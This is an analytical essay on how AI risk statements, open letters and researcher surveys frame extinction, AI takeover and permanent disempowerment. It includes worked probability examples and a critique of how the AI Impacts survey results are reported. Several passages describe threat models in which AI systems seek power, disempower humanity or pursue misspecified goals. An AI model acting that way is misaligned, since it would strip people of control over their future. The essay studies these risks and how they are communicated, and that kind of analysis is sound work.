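# Extinction Framing in AI Risk Statements, Surveys and Published Probability Estimates

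## Extinction, takeover and disempowerment as separate outcomes

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the danger as human extinction, the death of every person. The probability estimates that accompany these warnings come from surveys, forecasting studies and personal guesses, and many of them cover other outcomes, such as AI systems taking control of the world or humanity losing its say over the future while people go on living. An estimate may therefore not match the warning it accompanies, and readers can check this only if they know which outcome the estimate covers.

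Evan Hubinger and Carlsmith have both given estimates of more than 10%, but for different events. In September 2026 Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, began at about 5% and raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022. This is the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this could happen through extinction, or in a way that relies heavily on peaceful means, such as selling people useful goods and services.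 Carlsmith's estimate could therefore cover outcomes in which nobody dies, while Hubinger's excludes any outcome with survivors.

### The terms

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "extinction" in the strict sense, meaning that no humans are left. A catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. If the survivors are too few to reproduce, extinction occurs only when the last of them dies. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this definition makes a prediction of extinction hard to support, because people live all over the planet and some of them depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the people who are hardest to reach.

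Probability estimates for extinction sometimes define it slightly differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus for extinction "or almost extinction", which doesn't require everyone to die. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, requires every human to be dead within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. But it also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

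An AI takeover occurs when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies. Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans, so long as the systems largely keep their side of the deals. Under that definition, a society could gradually trade away its power to AI systems that honour every contract without undergoing a takeover, though its people might end up just as powerless as they would after one.

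Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost control over its future for good, while some or all people remain alive. A takeover can cause it within a week, but it can also happen without one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems make them better or more cheaply. Each step may be reasonable, and humans may even keep formal authority throughout, yet they lose the means of changing course. People routinely delegate decisions and take them back, so disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains.

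The distinction between extinction and disempowerment roughly matches the one that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws between dying and having a bad future. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and disempowerment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of Bostrom's four categories, "bangs", consists of sudden extinctions, and it includes a badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop much further. In "shrieks" and "whimpers", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been worth having. Bostrom says that a world war with conventional weapons, or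 a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be dreadful but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord sorts the catastrophes by what they leave behind: a world without humans, a world with no civilisation and no way to rebuild it, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares Ord's definition with one of Bostrom's later definitions and finds them essentially equivalent.

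*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a hypothetical case to argue against treating extinction as the only test of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If extinction is the test, the catastrophe is the volcano. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage was done when the regime took hold, and they want a term that reflects this.

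Applying the wider term, "existential catastrophe", requires a judgement about value, whereas extinction depends only on whether any humans are alive. Carlsmith's argument has a separate premise for this judgement, which is that a future under AI rule would have lost most of its value. Someone who expected AI systems to create an excellent future while pursuing their own values could accept that humans will lose power permanently and still deny that this is an existential catastrophe. Greaves likewise allows that another kind of being could replace humans without catastrophe, if the replacements were intelligent and could feel.

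The term p(doom) refers to an informal, single-number estimate of the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI, and its meaning varies with the speaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the outcomes people usually have in mind. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for "AI catastrophe", which could mean any of these outcomes.

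### Four futures under these definitions

The table applies the terms to four invented futures. In the two where people live under AI rule, assume that the rule never ends.

| Future | Extinction | AI takeover | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | No, as nobody is left to disempower | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and keep a few thousand people alive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the usual view |
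| AI systems seize power and most people live on under their rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the usual view |
| AI is never in charge, but an AI-assisted war kills most people | No | No | No | Only if the survivors can never recover |

The future with a few thousand survivors is the one whose classification depends most on wording. It is not extinction under the strict definition, but a study with a threshold of "almost extinct" might count it. The phrase "on the usual view" marks the value judgement that Carlsmith treats separately.

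The war might kill five billion people, but neither Bostrom nor Ord would call it existential if the survivors could rebuild. Permanent, mostly peaceful AI rule might kill almost nobody and still count as existential. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude from cases like these that a death count cannot measure how bad an outcome is for humanity's long-term future. The label "existential" also doesn't indicate how many people now alive would die, which I think anyone mainly worried about their own family would accept.

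### The arithmetic

A takeover does not settle whether everyone dies. AI systems with complete power might kill people because it helped them win or because their industry made the planet unlivable, and they might spare people because they cared about them slightly or because someone else paid them to. Anyone who wants a figure for extinction therefore needs at least three numbers:

chance of extinction from AI = (chance of takeover × chance of extinction given takeover) + chance of extinction by other AI routes

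The last term covers futures in which AI helps to kill everyone without taking power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: humans losing control of very powerful AI, and humans using it as a weapon. The second belongs mostly in this term. The term must exclude every case with a takeover, so that no future is counted twice. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly divide existential risk into outcomes with and without a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and they warn against dropping either part unless one is prepared to say its probability is zero. All the numbers must also refer to the same period and use the same definitions, so Hubinger's estimate for a decade could not be added to Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

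Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 20%. If it happens, they give a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 40% chance that 70% of people die, and a 50% chance that 2% die. They also see a 5% chance that people use AI in an enormously destructive war without a takeover. They give such a war a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing 60% of people.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of people who die | Chance × share |
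|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, everyone dies | 2% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Takeover, most people die | 8% | 70% | 5.6% |
| Takeover, few people die | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| War without takeover, everyone dies | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| War without takeover, most people die | 4.5% | 60% | 2.7% |
| None of these | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of extinction is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.005, or 2.5%. The last column adds up to 11%, which is the expected share of people who die, averaged across the outcomes and weighted by their probabilities. With eight billion people alive, that is 880 million expected deaths. Extinction accounts for less than a quarter of them.

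Expected fatalities can be high even when extinction is unlikely, because a future in which 70% of people die raises the average a lot without adding to the chance of extinction. The gap is clearer in the takeover futures alone, where the chance of extinction is 10% and expected fatalities are 39%. Expected fatalities can never be lower than the chance of extinction, but they can be much higher. Someone certain that AI would kill 99% of humanity and spare the rest would put expected fatalities at 99% and the chance of extinction at zero.

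If a journalist asked the person in the example for a p(doom), they could honestly answer 2.5% for extinction, 20% for takeover, or 20.5% for existential catastrophe. The last figure assumes that takeover is permanent and that the survivors of the war recover.

Two people can also give the same probability of extinction while disagreeing sharply about takeover. Suppose Ana thinks takeover has a 10% chance of happening and is sure it would kill everyone, while Ben thinks it has a 40% chance of happening and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both arrive at a 10% chance of extinction through takeover, but Ben also sees a 30% chance that people survive under AI rule, an outcome Ana rules out.

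### Overstating, understating and obscuring

Speakers have reason to prefer the word "extinction" because it is easy to understand. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that extinction is the "most graspable" form of existential risk, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever it will work, because "existential risk" is jargon. But the word "extinction" can still mislead in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

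The word "extinction" overstates a risk when it leads an audience to think the death of every human is more likely than the speaker's own estimates, or the available evidence, support. The person in the example would overstate the risk by announcing a 20% chance of extinction, because 20% is their estimate for takeover and their estimate for extinction is 2.5%. They would be mislabeling a forecast, whereas someone who sincerely believes in a 20% chance of extinction on poor evidence has made a bad forecast but reported it accurately. A warning without a number can also overstate the risk if it leads listeners to think that a takeover would automatically kill everyone.

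Extinction framing understates a risk when it omits other terrible outcomes and so leads an audience to think the total danger is smaller than the underlying estimates or evidence support. In the example, "I put extinction at 2.5%" would be accurate, but a listener who took it for the full extent of the speaker's worry would miss an 18% chance that humanity survives a takeover and never regains control, as well as most of the expected deaths.

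Extinction framing obscures a risk when the audience cannot tell which outcome a warning or a number refers to. This can happen without raising or lowering anyone's estimate of the risk. If a survey question asks for one probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, the resulting figure may be accurate for the pair. But if a headline then calls it the chance of extinction, readers cannot tell how much of it refers to extinction alone. Something similar has happened to Ord's best-known estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which leaves out the futures in which people survive a collapse or live on in a permanent dystopia.

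## The 2023 extinction statement and what its signatories endorsed

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

Extinction is the only outcome of AI that the sentence names. It leaves out takeover, loss of control and disempowerment, and it gives no probability, date, account of how everyone would die, or policy that might prevent extinction. The words "from AI" could cover both an AI system that kills people for its own ends and people who use AI to build a weapon. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called the reference to risks from AI ambiguous but took it to imply "an autonomous rogue agent". They objected that a "rogue human" with AI's help was likely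 to cause the same harms much earlier.

Taken literally, the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority: the world should work on extinction risk from AI as seriously as it works on those two dangers. This leaves open whether the three are equally likely or equally deadly. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the extinction risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". But a pandemic or a nuclear war can deserve priority without threatening to kill everyone, so readers who judge the danger by the comparison will think it milder than readers who judge it by the word "extinction".

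### How the wording came about

In a short preamble, the center explained that people increasingly discuss AI's dangers but can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted the statement to open up discussion of those risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

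Hendrycks kept the text short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about the nature of the risks or what to do. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, similarly reports that the main point can get lost in a longer statement and that "people might object to small details". Hendrycks hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policies.

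David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that he had "initiated" the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from the week after the statement's publication, describes the text as "written by the Center for AI Safety". These accounts could both be true if Krueger proposed a statement and the center's staff drafted it, but neither shows who chose which words.

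No reason for choosing "extinction" over "existential risk" or "catastrophe" appears in Krueger's testimony, Hendrycks's remarks to Roose and to Fortune, the preamble or the press release. Two motives seem plausible, though both are guesses. Krueger told the committee that extinction from AI had long been a taboo subject, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Anyone who wanted to break that taboo had a reason to use the word. "Extinction" is also the plainer term, which is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend it over "existential risk".

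The center left disempowerment out of the statement, although it was evidently worried about people losing power to AI. In the press release, Hendrycks listed disempowerment with malicious use and misinformation among "immediate AI risks", which he distinguished from the risk that future AI systems could threaten human existence. He presumably meant something milder than permanent disempowerment, which can hardly be an immediate risk. A week later, however, the center's newsletter carried a warning that natural selection would tend to favour AI systems that disempower human beings.

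### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, according to Roose. The list is headed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) also signed. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees added their names. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

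Many signatories did not work on AI, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked McKibben whether the statement might draw attention away from the climate. McKibben answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that one could always hope it would deal with one of these challenges in time.

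LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak did not sign either, although both had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development two months earlier. It is hard to infer someone's views from a missing signature. LeCun had publicly dismissed fears of extinction from AI, but Musk had voiced them for years, and the center may not have asked him to sign.

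### What a signature committed people to

Anyone who agrees that reducing a risk should be a global priority accepts that the risk exists and that reducing it would be worth a great deal of effort, but doesn't commit to a particular probability. With eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still reasonably want a global effort to prevent it and sign the statement sincerely. So could someone who puts the chance at 50%, which amounts to four billion expected deaths.

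Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher with one of the bleakest views in the field, signed the statement with its breadth in mind. According to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, he thought the sentence sounded equally true to people who believe the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide variety of tasks) to kill everyone unless there is a desperate effort to stop it. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote.

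In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", and that this could be more likely than not. The estimate dates from January 2026, so it may not reflect what Krueger believed in 2023. It also covers disempowerment and extinction together, so it differs from the claim in the 2023 statement.

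The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the statement without believing that AI could cause extinction. Two days after its publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought the danger was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, serious but no cause for panic, and had read the statement that way. He had reasoned that the world could put as much effort into AI risk as it does into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". Headlines such as the BBC's "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" surprised him, and he conceded that the word "extinction" had deserved more attention than the comparison.

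I don't think the newspapers misread the text. If mitigating a risk of extinction deserves priority, then there must be such a risk, so Schneier's signature conflicted with his opinion. But the case shows that signing the statement doesn't prove that someone believes in extinction risk. Schneier may have been the only signatory in this position, or there may have been many others who never wrote about it.

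The list of signatories also can't replace a survey, in which each person would have to give a number for a defined outcome. Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a major scientific advance that nobody could predict, and Schneier agreed. They had no survey of the signatories to support this guess, and the statement gives no date that could confirm or refute it.

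### The objections and the replies

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini objected that the statement warned that AI might end humanity without explaining how. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had a similar difficulty, and responded with *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). Ng expressed respect for scientists who had signed, but called for a conversation about "the realistic risks".

In an email to CBS MoneyWatch, Hendrycks outlined "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including the use of AI to create unusually deadly bioweapons (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he blamed an arms race between countries and corporations to build powerful systems that nobody fully understands or controls. The Center for AI Safety later published *An Overview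 of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which its *AI Safety Newsletter #11* introduced as an answer to the question of why AI is such a risk.

These replies answer only part of the objection. An arms race could explain why people would build dangerous AI, but not how that AI would kill everyone. A bioweapon could kill billions and still miss people in remote places. Krueger's testimony to the Canadian committee comes closer to a mechanism for extinction. Krueger argued that developers can give AI systems the goals they want only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent AI (one much smarter than people in every area) to pursue its own goals with the resources humans need to survive. That could kill people in remote places too. But the signatories had not endorsed Krueger's argument or any of Hendrycks's pathways, because the center had left the mechanism out so that people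 who disagreed about it could sign.

Other critics suspected the companies' motives. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing but allowed that most signatories meant well. Meyer thought the lack of detail partly attracted leaders such as Altman, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it.

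Lazar and colleagues were more worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves. They pointed out that the executives on the list were ideally placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and argued that the regulations these executives had proposed would entrench them further. Roose reports that Altman, for instance, had supported requiring makers of large, advanced models to get a government licence.

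The sentence contains no proposal for a licence or any other rule, so signing it did not directly advance that agenda, though it may have helped to create demand for such rules. The suspicion also fits some signatories much better than others. Among the first fifty people on the center's list, about as many have university posts as work for companies. McKibben and Tribe had no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of OpenAI's products, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers. If the executives had selfish motives, their signatures are weaker evidence of what they believed, but those motives would not affect whether AI could cause extinction.

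Critics also questioned the conduct of the executives who signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely. Lazar and colleagues argued that if the executives thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. An executive could answer that the danger was further off, which is compatible with the statement because it specifies no timeframe, but would then have to explain why extinction should take priority over more urgent problems.

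Some critics therefore say that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Goudarzi reports that the linguist Emily Bender compared the signatories to people who shout "Look a monster!" to draw attention away from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Baker made the same charge and added the exploitation of workers to the list. Lazar and colleagues asked "why focus on extinction in particular?" when AI also threatens to deepen inequality and undermine freedom, risks that people could start reducing immediately. They accepted that extreme risks should be part of the conversation, but not that they should dominate it.

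Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. The center's newsletter also backed proposals from researchers who work on present harms. The AI Now Institute had proposed making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, and the center argued that this liability could cover anything from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons. The institute also called for humans to be able to override an AI system's decisions, which the center saw as another shared solution.

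I find the reply convincing about policy, since a liability law could reduce both kinds of harm. It is less convincing about attention, because a society that could manage several risks might still neglect the less dramatic ones. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether extinction warnings have this effect.

The argument from urgency has held up less well. Lazar and colleagues assumed that dangerous AI was some way off, but in January 2026 Krueger expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years. Someone who shares that forecast can't leave extinction risk for later. They could still agree with Lazar and colleagues that the concentration of power deserves as much attention as extinction risk, and so could someone who thinks AI takeover is likely but expects most people to survive it.

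### The Future of Life Institute's letter and statement

Musk and Wozniak had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March. Its specific demand is that AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. The word "extinction" is not in the letter. The worst outcomes appear as questions, alongside others about propaganda and the automation of jobs. These include whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

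Loss of control of civilization is close to disempowerment, although the March letter does not specify whether the loss would be permanent. "Replace us" could mean that people die out or that they stop mattering. A footnote supporting the letter's claim of "profound risks to society and humanity" cites Carlsmith's report, whose estimate covers disempowerment whether or not people die. So the March letter covered the main fear of a person who expected humans to survive under AI rule, but the May statement did not.

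The March letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, but few from the leading AI companies. Altman criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely. The Center for AI Safety persuaded Altman and other company leaders to sign a single sentence that named a more frightening outcome but made no demand.

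On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another short text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which soon had almost 65,000 signatures. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), dated March 2026 on its website, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably".

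That statement does not mention extinction or any other outcome. Hardin's announcement lists the dangers, starting with "economic displacement and disempowerment", then the loss of freedoms and civil liberties, the erosion of dignity and human control, national security risks, and "even the possibility of human ...". Hardin thus presents extinction as the most extreme of these dangers, but doesn't indicate how likely any of them is. Because disempowerment appears next to economic displacement, it might refer only to people losing their jobs and bargaining power.

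Individual signatories described the outcome in their own words. In a comment that Hardin quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described superintelligence as a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity and not replace it.

Russell and Bengio signed all three texts, including the March 2023 letter, which raises the risk of losing control of civilization, and the May 2023 sentence, which raises the risk of extinction. Readers who had seen only one of those two might disagree about what Russell and Bengio feared. Their signatures are compatible with fearing either outcome or both, and don't show which one they thought more likely.

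## Researcher surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked thousands of AI researchers to put probabilities on AI risks, which signatories of the 2023 statement did not have to do. In its best-known result, the median researcher gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People often repeat this as a 5% chance of extinction, although the question covers both outcomes.

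Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 post about the survey's methods, she wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon. They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the latest published answers date from October 2023. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for "extinction or extreme disempowerment" from a survey dated December 2024. These figures might come from the 2024 survey, but that is only a guess.

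### Whom AI Impacts asked

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three other conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses for researchers who had published in these venues in 2022. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. The paper's peer-reviewed version of October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 responses to the 2022 survey, a rate of 17%.

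The team offered respondents $50 each and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that researchers worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. Respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, which makes the 2023 results easier to compare with those from 2022.

To keep the survey short, the team showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. Everyone received a question about AI's long-run impact, which mentions extinction as an example. Each person then received one of three versions of the combined question. About half got the most general version, and about a quarter got each of the others. Because the versions were assigned at random, the three groups should hold similar views, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the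 wording.

Only 655 people answered the version about the next 100 years, because the other three-quarters of respondents received a different version. This design has misled some readers into thinking that those people refused to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### Four questions and their answers

For the long-run question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

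The other three questions begin "What probability do you put on" and concern the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the 2023 results, with X standing for that outcome.

| Version | Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
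| General | "future AI advances causing" X | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" X | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances causing" X "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. Two writers may therefore be describing the same set of answers when one quotes the median of 5% and the other quotes the mean of 16.2%. Respondents also have to decide which kinds of disempowerment are "similarly" permanent and severe to extinction, and they might disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule qualifies.

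The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys. The general and loss-of-control versions had the same medians in 2022 and 2023, but only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022, so the 2023 figures are more reliable. A different team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst outcome.

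In the table, the mean for "extremely bad" is much lower than the mean for the general version. This is odd because "extremely bad" seems to be the broadest category, since it could include a terrible future without extinction or disempowerment. The format may be responsible, because people who must divide 100% among five boxes may put less in the last one than people who consider that outcome alone. Some researchers may also think humans could permanently lose control without the result being extremely bad, a value judgement that Carlsmith treats as a separate premise. Grace and colleagues took the similar medians as a hint that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or comparable disempowerment, but the gap between the means weakens that inference.

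### The narrower question that drew higher answers

If humans' inability to control AI leads to extinction or disempowerment, then AI advances have led to it too. But AI advances could also lead to it without any loss of control, for example if a terrorist group used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a plague. The general version of the question covers every future that the loss-of-control version covers, so its answers should have been at least as high.

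The general question about extinction or disempowerment drew lower estimates than the question about loss of control. The median was 5% against 10%, and the mean was 16.2% against 19.4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means is more than twice its standard error of about 1.2. The general question also had the lower mean in 2022, at 15.7% against 20.5%.

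The most natural explanation is that "inability to control" gives respondents a specific cause to picture, whereas "future AI advances" leaves them to think of how things might go wrong. The phrase may also bring disempowerment to mind, because people who cannot control the most powerful systems have already lost much of their power. In that case, the higher answers might reflect more thought about disempowerment and no greater expectation of extinction. A few respondents may also have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely the catastrophe would be if humans had already lost control.

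Whatever the reason, the median doubled when the stated cause changed, even though the outcome was described in the same words. Subtracting another survey's result from this one is therefore a risky way to estimate the share for extinction, because the difference might come from the phrasing rather than the outcome. The same respondents' automation forecasts are an even more striking example. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

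The finding also weakens one of Grace's arguments. She reasons that if some people give at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk and others give at least 5% to the general version, the whole group must put the general risk at 5% or more. That would follow if people answered consistently, but answers to the loss-of-control version show that they may not. Her conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because the half of the sample who saw the general version gave a median of 5% directly.

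The 100-year version had a slightly lower mean than the general version, as expected for a narrower question. Taken at face value, the two means imply that nearly nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century.

### From a combined answer to a claim about extinction

Extinction and permanent disempowerment cannot both happen, so a researcher's answer to the combined question is the sum of two probabilities, and the survey records only the total. The published results are compatible with extinction making up a tenth of everyone's answer to the general version, which would put the median estimate for extinction at 0.5% and the mean at 1.6%. They are also compatible with extinction making up nine-tenths, which would put the median at 4.5% and the mean at 14.6%.

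Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that the question doesn't show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She explains that the team made it broader because they were interested in "scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity", not only those where every human is dead. She thinks there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, and that it "can be misleading" to simplify the results to a risk of extinction if many respondents had something else in mind. She adds that extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind, so the shorthand could also mislead people about how the catastrophe would happen.

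Her reason for combining them makes sense for some purposes. A government that wanted to know whether AI might end humanity's control over its future would need the combined probability, and a question about extinction alone would miss much of what worries people such as Carlsmith. But asking about each outcome separately would have provided the combined probability as well as the individual ones.

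The evidence for a low share is weak. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers often express more concern about other issues. Neither point shows how a typical respondent divided a 5% answer. A researcher could worry most about misinformation and still think that, if AI did permanently end human control, it would probably kill everyone.

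Another part of the 2023 survey came closer to separating the outcomes, although it measured concern rather than probability. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and ranked the scenarios from most to least extreme concern. False information came first. A powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals that become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions came tenth. A reduced role is much milder than permanent disempowerment, and a scenario can cause concern either because it is likely or because it would be terrible. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that researchers find sudden catastrophe more worrying than a loss of influence.

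The papers' own headings and captions encouraged the simplification. Both versions present the results of the combined questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and a graph caption calls them "three questions on human extinction". A table in Grace and colleagues' preprint gives the full wording, including disempowerment, but its caption describes the answers as the probability "that AI causes human extinction". The abstracts refer more carefully to outcomes "as bad as human extinction". The peer-reviewed version kept the heading, though it came out in the same month as Grace's warning about the shorthand.

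Some journalists and other researchers left out disempowerment when they reported the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The magazine's own account of the question puts disempowerment in brackets. A Gizmodo picture caption omitted it, saying that some researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans being unable to control AI systems "causing human extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the mean for the 100-year version of the question as a "14.4% extinction risk" and places it above a list of individual estimates ranging from less than 0.01% to 99.9%.

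Reporting the combined probability of extinction or disempowerment as the probability of extinction can overstate what researchers believe but cannot understate it, because extinction alone cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment.

### Objections to the framing and the sample

The critics in Scientific American had a different complaint, that the survey exaggerated the danger as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The long-run question does include that assumption, but the three combined versions do not, and their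 medians are just as high or higher.

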